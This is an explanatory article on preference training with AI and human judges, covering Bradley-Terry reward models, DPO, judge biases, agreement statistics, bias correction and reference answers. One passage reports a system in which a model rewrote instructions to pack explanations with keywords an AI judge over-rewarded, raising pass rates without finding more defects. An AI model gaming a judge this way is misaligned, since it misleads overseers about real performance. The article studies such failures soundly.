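# Anchoring AI preference judges to human judgement, and whether mixing human and AI judges stabilises training

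## How human and AI judgements enter preference training

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect two answers to the same question, record which one is better, and use many thousands of these records to change how the model answers. People once made all of these choices, but AI judges now make many of them. An AI judge is a language model that reads both answers and picks one, or scores a single answer. AI judges are cheap and fast, but their choices can differ from people's. Developers therefore try to anchor them, which means tying their verdicts to a human reference, such as a set of comparisons made by people. Some developers also mix human and AI verdicts in one training set. They may want a better model or a steadier training run, and achieving one is weak evidence of achieving the other.

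### From two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example of a user comparing two answers. The user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer. Training receives only this choice, called a preference label, which does not record whether the user cared about the name, the caveat or the length. Developers accept this limited information because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

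To learn from labels, developers need a rule that connects them to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show which answer is preferred but not whether either is good.

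A reward model estimates these scores. Developers build it by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They then train the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The objective has a second term:

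$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model (the subscript does not refer to human references), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from it. A larger $\beta$ penalises this movement more heavily. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. A policy that moves too far from the starting model can get high scores for answers that people dislike, a problem called over-optimisation.

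Direct Preference Optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the policy that best satisfies the objective above is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned round, this expresses the score through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only score differences, the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

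$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

An answer's implicit score is thus $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since training began.

### What one wrong label does

Each DPO step makes the winning answer $y_w$ more likely and the losing answer $y_l$ less likely. The size of the step depends on a weight, $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit score. The weight is large when $\hat r$ is higher for the losing answer than for the winning one, which contradicts the label.

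Suppose a question has a short, accurate answer and a long, padded one. People prefer the short answer, and training has already given it a lead of two points. A correct label now has a weight of 0.12, while a label favouring the padded answer has a weight of 0.88 and pushes the policy the wrong way more than seven times as hard. The formula can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the policy has yet to learn. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct labels during training, describes the result as "a direct gradient on the policy". With a separate reward model, the error affects the policy indirectly. The padded answer's score rises relative to the short one's, and reinforcement learning then applies the altered scoring to prompts that nobody labelled.

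Over many pairs, the pattern of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose people would always choose the short answer on pairs like this one, and a judge gets a random fifth of them wrong. The pushes balance where $\sigma(\text{lead}) = 0.8$, a lead of 1.39 points. This random label noise weakens the preference the policy learns, but the short answer still comes out ahead. If the judge instead picks the padded answer in 60% of such pairs, the pushes balance at a lead of −0.41 and the policy learns the opposite of what people want. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this systematic bias.

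Real training runs stop well before any such balance, so random noise also harms the trained models. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a test in which researchers randomly flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, then tested the trained models on clean data. Every method performed worse as more labels were flipped, and plain DPO was highly sensitive.

### Ten thousand pairs, five hundred human labels

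Consider a developer with 10,000 answer pairs. An AI judge labels all of them, and people label 500 drawn at random. On the 9,500 pairs with only an AI label, the judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time. The other 500 allow a direct comparison:

| | People prefer the longer answer | People prefer the shorter answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the longer answer | 265 (53%) | 75 (15%) | 340 (68%) |
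| Judge prefers the shorter answer | 25 (5%) | 135 (27%) | 160 (32%) |
| Total | 290 (58%) | 210 (42%) | 500 |

The judge and people disagree on 100 pairs, or 20%. The judge chose the longer answer in 75 of those, so its errors favour length. People also like longer answers to some extent, so the problem is only how much further the judge's preference goes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that could see only which answer was longer would learn from the human labels that length is worth 0.32 points, the logarithm of 58/42. It would learn a value of 0.75 from the judge's labels on the same pairs, which would give a policy trained against it more than twice the incentive to pad its answers.

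### How AI labels came in

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large pool of comparisons to combine human and AI judgements. The team wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two candidate answers marked A and B, and one of 16 written principles picked at random, such as an instruction to choose what a wise and polite person would be more likely to say. They used the probabilities the model assigned to A and B as the label, but limited them when the model reasoned before choosing. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The team added 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons and trained one preference model (also called a reward model) on the whole set.

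In the hybrid pool, people supplied every label for helpfulness and the AI judge supplied every label for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues noted that they could have mixed the sources on both qualities, but chose not to because they wanted to show what AI labels could do alone. A year later, the "more standard" baseline in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) was a preference model with the same mixed design.

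Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. This result may not be due only to the source of the labels, because the two assistants also started reinforcement learning from different models and the instructions to raters had changed. Workers who made the older human labels chose the less harmful answer, which was often an evasive refusal, whereas those who rated the finished assistants were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Training for too long also led to over-optimisation, with assistants becoming harsh or adding stock reassurance to most replies.

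Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the cleaner test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The work dates from 2023, and its Google PaLM 2 models are long out of date. For each of three tasks, the team trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a large PaLM 2 model, then trained a small policy against each reward model. Human raters compared the policies with a baseline without preference training.

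| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's agreement with held-out human labels, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| The same, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| The same, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |

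The differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and correcting for length lowered their win rates to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels. Length therefore explained part of the gain over the baseline, but the two policies still performed about equally. The lower half of the table is more surprising, because reward models that agreed less with people produced policies that people liked as much or more. A judge's agreement with human labels is thus an imperfect guide to the quality of the model it will train.

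Lee and colleagues also trained a summarisation reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was again not significant. They suggested that other ways of combining the labels might do better, such as using a far larger share of AI labels. They tested only quality on one task, so it remains unclear whether mixing makes training steadier.

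AI labels have since become a default. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at one dollar to more than ten, against less than a cent for an AI label. He adds that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, he says that no study has mapped the right balance between human and AI labels across all domains. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Human labels can also lean one way, however, as those of Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they rewarded evasive refusals.

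### Two kinds of human reference

A developer can tie a judge to human preference labels or to answers that people wrote, and the two can conflict. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, raters preferred the trained policies' summaries to the human-written ones about 80% of the time, regardless of which labels the policy was trained on. A judge that rewarded closeness to the human summaries would have marked down the summaries that raters preferred. Written answers can still supply facts that a judge lacks. Labels cannot, because they only record a choice between two answers, but they measure preference directly.

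### Four meanings of stability

Researchers use "stable" to describe several properties of training. Four of them matter when choosing between human and AI judges, and a training run can have one without the others.

The first is a small difference between repeated runs. A number called the random seed determines the chance elements of training, so developers can repeat a run with different seeds and compare the results. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) does this for a model that detects faked faces and learns partly from an AI judge. Across three seeds, the model's error rate was 0.277 ± 0.005 on one unfamiliar test set and 0.413 ± 0.012 on a harder one. The paper links the wider spread to noise in the judge, but three seeds are too few to separate that cause from the difficulty of the test.

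Stability can also mean that a single run does not collapse. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes runs that broke down after 350 steps with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. A set of fixes, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, extended this to 950 steps. With a reward model of 72 billion parameters, training was stable without the fixes, which suggests that the quality of the judge matters, although the policy was also different. Collapse can be repeatable, in which case the runs are stable in the first sense but not in this one. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a study of a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reports settings in which all three seeds collapsed in the same batch.

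A third meaning of stability is the absence of drift over training rounds. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. Developers can collect new labels and train again, but repeated training on a model's own output can narrow what it produces. Lambert reports that adding human data, using varied sources and filtering strictly help to prevent this narrowing. That advice concerns training data in general, so it does not establish that human preference labels keep a judge from drifting.

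The fourth meaning of stability is low sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate or $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues meant this at least partly when they called DPO "stable", since they stressed how little tuning it needs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with better "training stability" without specifying which kind. Stability can also mean other things, such as smoothness within a run. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) measures how much the training objective jumps from one step to the next, but a run can score well on that measure while moving smoothly towards answers that people dislike.

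## Measuring how far an AI judge departs from human judgement

Before training starts, developers can measure how far a judge's preferences differ from people's, in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the pairs that the model will train on.
2. Have several people label each pair, without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's.
3. Run the judge on the same pairs twice, once with the answers in each order.
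4. Compare the judge with the people, and the people with each other.
5. Break the disagreements down by direction (towards longer or shorter answers, for example) and by type of prompt.

The sample has to come from the training pairs because a judge's error rate depends on what it is judging. A judge may do well on a public benchmark where one answer is clearly better, but much worse when both answers come from the same model and differ only slightly. The sample also has to be random, since error rates measured on pairs that developers selected for difficulty don't apply to the rest.

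The test should also use the same judging format as training, whether the judge picks between two answers or scores one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that scores are likely to shift more than choices when the judge model changes.

### Agreement, kappa and two error rates

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and people prefer the same response. In the running example, that is 400 of the 500 shared pairs, or 80%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500}$, or about 3.5 percentage points either way.

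Raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 90% of pairs, and a judge ignores the answers and picks the longer one at random 90% of the time. The two will still agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides chose independently at their usual rates. The random judge has a kappa of zero. In the running example, $p_e = 0.68 \times 0.58 + 0.32 \times 0.42 = 0.53$, so kappa is about 0.58, which means the judge's agreement is about 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

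Neither number shows which way the judge errs. Developers can see that from two separate rates, sensitivity and specificity, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. To use them on preferences, a developer first picks one outcome to count as positive, such as "the longer answer is better". Sensitivity is then how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the longer answer, which here is 265 of 290 pairs, or 0.91. Specificity is how often it agrees when they prefer the shorter answer, which is 135 of 210 pairs, or 0.64. This judge therefore picks the longer answer in more than a third of the pairs where people prefer the shorter one.

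### Why 50 pairs are too few

The judge chose the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people did. To estimate how precise that gap is, we can score each pair +1 if only the judge chose the longer answer (15% of pairs), −1 if only people did (5%), and 0 if they agreed. The average score is 0.10 and the variance is $0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$.

With 50 pairs, the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.19/50}$, or about 12 points either way. A developer who measured a 10-point gap on such a sample could not rule out that the judge has no bias towards length. With 500 pairs, the margin falls to about 4 points. The margin for each type of prompt depends on the number of pairs of that type, and a sample of 500 split equally among ten types has only 50 of each.

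### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Developers can detect it without human labels by swapping the two answers, which doesn't affect their quality, and checking whether the verdict changes. But some verdicts change for other reasons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a judge that changed about 2.9% of its verdicts when it repeated the same comparisons at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Developers should therefore repeat some comparisons in the same order before attributing changes to position.

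*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports both checks for a model that compared political statements. Repeating identical requests changed 1.4% of the winners, while swapping the order of the statements changed 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. Similar rates of change can occur with different biases, as the model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first study but had almost no overall lean in the other.

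If a judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human label. Swapping therefore need not lower average accuracy, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. But on these pairs the judge is right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

The size of the position bias differs greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the verdicts that changed with order on SummEval, a dataset of article summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 such cases, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 329, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 142. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A judge's bias on a developer's own task may therefore run in the opposite direction to the published figure.

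*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures position bias by adding a term $b$ to the score of the answer shown first in a Bradley-Terry model. If $b$ is 1, the first of two equally good answers wins 73% of the time. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders restores a tie to 50% but understates clear preferences. With the same bias, a two-point lead comes out at 84% when it should be 88%. The team collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges and compared ways of combining them. When nearly every pair appeared in only one order, a method that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while methods that estimated $b$ stayed accurate. Removing position bias did not make the judges' preferences match people's.

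Developers can measure length bias only against human labels, as with the 10-point gap in the running example. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites earlier findings that language models favour outputs that are long or contain lists, regardless of quality.

There is also evidence of self-preference, in which a model rates its own outputs above those of other models. To check for this, a developer can take pairs in which one answer came from the judge's own model and compare how often the judge and people choose that answer. If the judge picks it in 65% of pairs and people in 55%, the 10-point gap suggests self-preference, although it could also arise because the judge favours the length or formatting typical of its model's answers. Comparing answers of similar length helps to rule out length as the cause.

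AI judges can also mistake polish for quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI judges that scored code from 1 to 5 in a commercial system. One gave a service 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style. A human expert gave it 1 because the service never released the memory it used and would eventually crash.

### Direction matters more than number

The following table uses the same 500 human labels to compare the judge from the running example with two invented judges whose errors fall equally in both directions.

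| | Running example | Even errors | More errors, still even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly chooses the longer answer | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Wrongly chooses the shorter answer | 25 | 50 | 70 |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Specificity | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Chooses the longer answer (people: 58%) | 68% | 58% | 58% |
| Value of length in a reward model (people: 0.32) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

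The first two judges have nearly the same agreement and kappa, although only the first would teach a model to pad its answers. The last judge makes 40 more errors than the first but still weights length as people do. Its extra errors still weaken the other preferences in the labels. More labels can partly make up for that, but they would not correct the first judge's bias toward longer answers.

Optimising against a judge also magnifies its consistent biases. Wahi observed this in a system where one language model rewrote another's instructions to raise the score from an AI judge. The judge gave too much credit for certain keywords. Under the rewritten instructions, the model packed every explanation with those keywords, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

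Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can still overstate or understate by up to 20 percentage points how often people prefer one kind of answer. The judge in the running example leans by 10 points, half that maximum.

Agreement can also vary by type of prompt, which an overall figure doesn't show. Suppose 300 of the 500 prompts ask for a piece of writing and 200 ask factual questions, and the AI judge disagrees with people on 40 of the writing prompts and 60 of the factual ones. Agreement is 87% on writing and 70% on facts. A developer who saw only the 80% average would not know to look for a judge that can check facts, or to send the factual pairs to people.

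### Correcting a rate

Once developers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate what people would have said about the 9,500 pairs with only AI labels. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let $\theta$ be the share of pairs in which people would prefer the longer answer, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge chooses the longer answer either correctly or by mistake, so the share of pairs in which it does so is

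$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.70 + 0.64 - 1}{0.64 + 0.91 - 1} \approx 0.62$$

The judge's 70% becomes about 62%. The formula fails when $q_0 + q_1 = 1$, because such a judge chooses the longer answer equally often whichever answer people prefer.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty, which comes mostly from the small human sample. In this example, the margin is about 6 points either way. The 500 human labels alone give 58%, with a margin of about 4 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise than the one from the human labels alone. The correction divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.56 here, and this magnifies every error in the measured rates.

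Current judges are often too inaccurate for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels used directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for it to do so. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and none was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

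The correction can also change how models rank. In another Chatbot Arena test, the team tried to recover the human ranking of six models, using 10% of the human labels to estimate the judge's errors. Across 100 random splits of the data, correcting Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts raised the number of exact matches with the human ranking from 0 to 37. Correcting GPT-4.1's verdicts lowered it from 86 to 46, because that judge already ranked the models well and the correction mainly added noise. With 40% of the labels, correction improved GPT-4.1's rankings too.

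A simpler method is to subtract the measured gap of 10 points from the judge's 70%, which gives 60%, with a margin of about 4 points. This estimate is more precise than the formula's, and subtraction works here because the 500 pairs are a random draw from the same pool. But it assumes that the gap stays the same. Suppose the next batch contains more questions that need short answers, and the judge chooses the longer answer in only 50% of pairs. Subtraction gives 40%, while the formula gives 26%. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the formula is right, because the judge has more chances to overrule a human preference for the short answer, which widens the gap.

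That condition can fail, for example, if a judge overrules people more often when the longer answer is three times as long than when it is slightly longer. A batch with larger differences in length would then have a lower specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a similar extension for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output. Each group needs enough human labels.

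A corrected rate doesn't identify which of the 9,500 labels are wrong, so correcting for those errors during training requires changing the training loss itself.

### A judge that did well on its own tuning data

Developers overestimate how well a judge agrees with humans if they test it on the same human labels they used to improve it. Wahi's team adjusted the instructions of a code-quality judge until its scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54 repositories.

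Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, saying that the instructions suited the 15 directories better than code in general. Chance may also have contributed, since 12 matches out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 93% even without any tuning. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model adjusted to their scores produced the reference scores for the other 39, so part of the drop could reflect disagreement between two models. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is harder to reach than agreement on which of two answers is better, so the 51.9% is not comparable with the running example's 80%.

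Even so, the 80% figure is not a sound measure of the judge. A developer with 500 human labels could use 250 to adjust the judge and keep 250 for a single final test. The margin of error on agreement would rise from 3.5 points to about 5, but this is worth accepting because tuning would not have inflated the result.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels are expensive, so it would help if AI verdicts could replace most of them. Dorner and colleagues found a limit on this when the goal is to estimate a model's score, such as the share of comparisons it wins according to people. Their setting combines a small random sample of human labels with any number of AI verdicts. The best method in this setting is a refined version of the subtraction above, known as prediction-powered inference, which relies less on the judge when its verdicts correlate weakly with people's.

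Even with unlimited AI verdicts, $n$ human labels can be worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the running example $\rho$ is 0.59. For estimating how often people prefer the longer answer, the 500 human labels are therefore worth no more than about 765, however many pairs the judge labels.

The limit is stricter when the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model under test succeeds. In that case $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of each human label. For example, if the model fails on 10% of prompts and the judge errs on 10% or more, the judge's errors are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to find, so its verdicts provide little information about how often the model fails.

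The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts and human samples drawn at random, and larger savings are possible in several situations. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make a set of human labels as useful as one up to four times its size. Such a judge can exist when checking an answer is much easier than writing one, or when developers have enough data to train a specialist judge. Judges that give probabilities also did somewhat better than those forced to choose. Probabilities keep information that a bare choice loses. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), one judge's probability of choosing a given answer lay between 0.2 and 0.8 on 43% of pairs.

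Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The models tested are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models developers use. The proof covers only measurement, and AI labels may replace a larger share of human labels in training, as they did in the PaLM 2 summarisation test.

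### When people disagree with each other

All of these calculations treat the human label as correct, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues state as an assumption. But people disagree on many pairs, and this limits how well any judge can score.

Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs, and on the other half 70% of people prefer one answer. A judge that always picks the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two randomly chosen people would agree 79% of the time. A judge with 80% agreement could therefore improve by at most 5 points, and already matches a person slightly more often than another person would. Without several labels per pair, a developer could not distinguish this judge from one that makes mistakes on a fifth of pairs with an obvious answer.

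How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. If some labellers misread the answers or interpreted the instructions differently, they can discuss the pair and settle on a label, as Wahi's engineers did for their 15 directories. But one person may want a brief reply and another a full explanation. Neither is wrong, and forcing a consensus would discard real information. It is then better to keep the votes and test whether the judge's probabilities match them. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, a judge that gives the popular answer a 99% chance is overconfident, even though it picked the majority's choice. Developers can also report agreement separately for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, where a mismatch is much more likely to be the judge's mistake.

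The measurement also depends on who the labellers are. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to assess AI answers to business decisions, acknowledges that other evaluators would produce different numbers. A whole group can share a bias, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they favoured evasive refusals, and adding more labellers from that group would not reveal it. Dorner and colleagues therefore treat poorly instructed crowdworkers like any other biased judge, whose labels need checking against a smaller, more trusted set. The trusted labels might come from experienced programmers for a coding assistant, or from a sample of users for a general chatbot.

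## Giving the judge a reference answer to compare against

Judges make some errors because they lack the relevant facts. If two answers give different boiling points for ethanol, a judge without the correct figure may choose the answer that sounds more confident. A developer can help by adding a reference answer to the judge's prompt, alongside the user's question and the two candidate answers. The judge can then check both candidates against the reference when choosing the better one.

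A person or a stronger model can write the reference, but using a model is far cheaper. Shi, Liu and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). However, a model's answer may differ from what people prefer.

### How the judge uses the reference

Earlier prompts gave the judge a reference answer but little guidance on how to use it. Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts with fuller instructions.

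RefEval presents the reference as an example of a successful answer. The judge should check the candidates' facts against the reference, work out how the reference meets the user's request, and consider how closely each candidate matches that standard. It should also mark down material that goes beyond the reference. Its main task is still to decide which candidate follows the user's instruction better.

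In RefMatch, the judge picks the candidate that is more similar to the reference. It first identifies the parts of the reference that matter for the request. It should ignore wording or formatting that a candidate shares with the reference if that candidate fails to do what the user asked.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the reference answer recommends salt. One candidate explains the salt method badly, while the other clearly explains a different method that works. A judge using RefEval has reason to choose the second candidate, whereas one using RefMatch would probably choose the first.

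### Weak judges gain most

The team tested these prompts on 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human preference labels. The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On average, the judges agreed with the human labels 79.1% of the time with RefEval, 77.7% with RefMatch, 73.7% with the team's own prompt without a reference, and 72.3% with a plain baseline prompt.

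The gains varied widely between judges:

| Judge | Plain baseline | Team's prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Llama 3 8B improved by 17 points over the baseline, but 12 of those points came from better instructions and only 5 from the reference. The paper's individual results for all 11 judges average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with RefEval. By that measure, the reference would add about 4 points, rather than the 5.4 implied by the overall figures.

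A reference also helps little without instructions for using it. With an older prompt that merely included GPT-4o's answer, the judges averaged 74.0%. They did almost as well, at 73.3%, when they wrote their own references for the same prompt.

Strong judges gained less from a reference answer. GPT-4o scored 86.8% without a reference and 87.6% when it used RefEval with its own answers as references. Its score fell to 84.6% with RefMatch, which asks the judge to look for similarity to the reference. Today's leading models are stronger than any judge in this test, so they would probably gain little from another model's answer unless it contained something they could not work out themselves.

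These accuracy figures also come mostly from pairs with a clear winner. The summarisation set, the largest of the five, contains only pairs on which all the human labellers agreed. The team left brainstorming and open-ended questions out of another set, partly because the answers were more subjective. A developer's training pairs may include many such prompts, and a reference answer could help less with those.

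References also made the judges agree with each other more often, in 81.4% of comparisons, up from 76.6%. Some of that increase follows from higher accuracy. But judges that share a reference can also repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train two small models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model first learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 reference answers. It then wrote five new answers to each prompt and judged all ten possible pairs itself, with the reference in view. The answers with the best and worst records became the winner and loser of a DPO training pair.

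To isolate the effect of the reference, the team repeated the second stage without giving the judge the reference answer. They also tried ArmoRM, an existing reward model. The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
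| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-V3 and from DPO itself. Showing the judge a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, could be due to chance, since each score there has a margin of error of about ±2 points. RefEval did about as well as ArmoRM or slightly better, without needing preference labels to train a separate reward model. It also beat ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, by 7 to 19 points.

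The quality of the references affected AlpacaEval scores much more than Arena-Hard scores. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, the Llama model trained with RefEval scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval, down from 73.1. Most of that loss had already appeared after the imitation stage. On Arena-Hard the model scored 58.3, almost the same as before. Even with the weaker references, training with RefEval gave higher scores than training with a judge that saw no reference, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Weaker references can therefore still help, but the gains differ so much that it is hard to predict their size.

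RefEval's gains also varied by type of task. They were large for both models on coding and maths, but on creative tasks RefEval clearly helped Llama and helped Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a judge needs more training to use a reference well on open-ended tasks, and Llama had already had more training than Qwen. With only two models, other differences between them could also explain the result.

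### Who wrote the references

In the accuracy tests, judges agreed more closely with human labels when given reference answers from GPT-4o. The training experiment instead used references from DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini, and AI judges scored the results. Those judges already favour DeepSeek-V3's answers, which score 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. Training a model to resemble DeepSeek-V3 could therefore raise its scores whether or not people liked the new answers more.

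Shi and colleagues ran a small test with human-edited references on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer has a superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone. An expert from the team revised GPT-4o's references for 23 of the prompts without seeing the candidate answers or the human labels, and so could not tailor the references to the right verdict.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval, GPT-4o's references | RefEval, with 23 edited | RefMatch, GPT-4o's references | RefMatch, with 23 edited |
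|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
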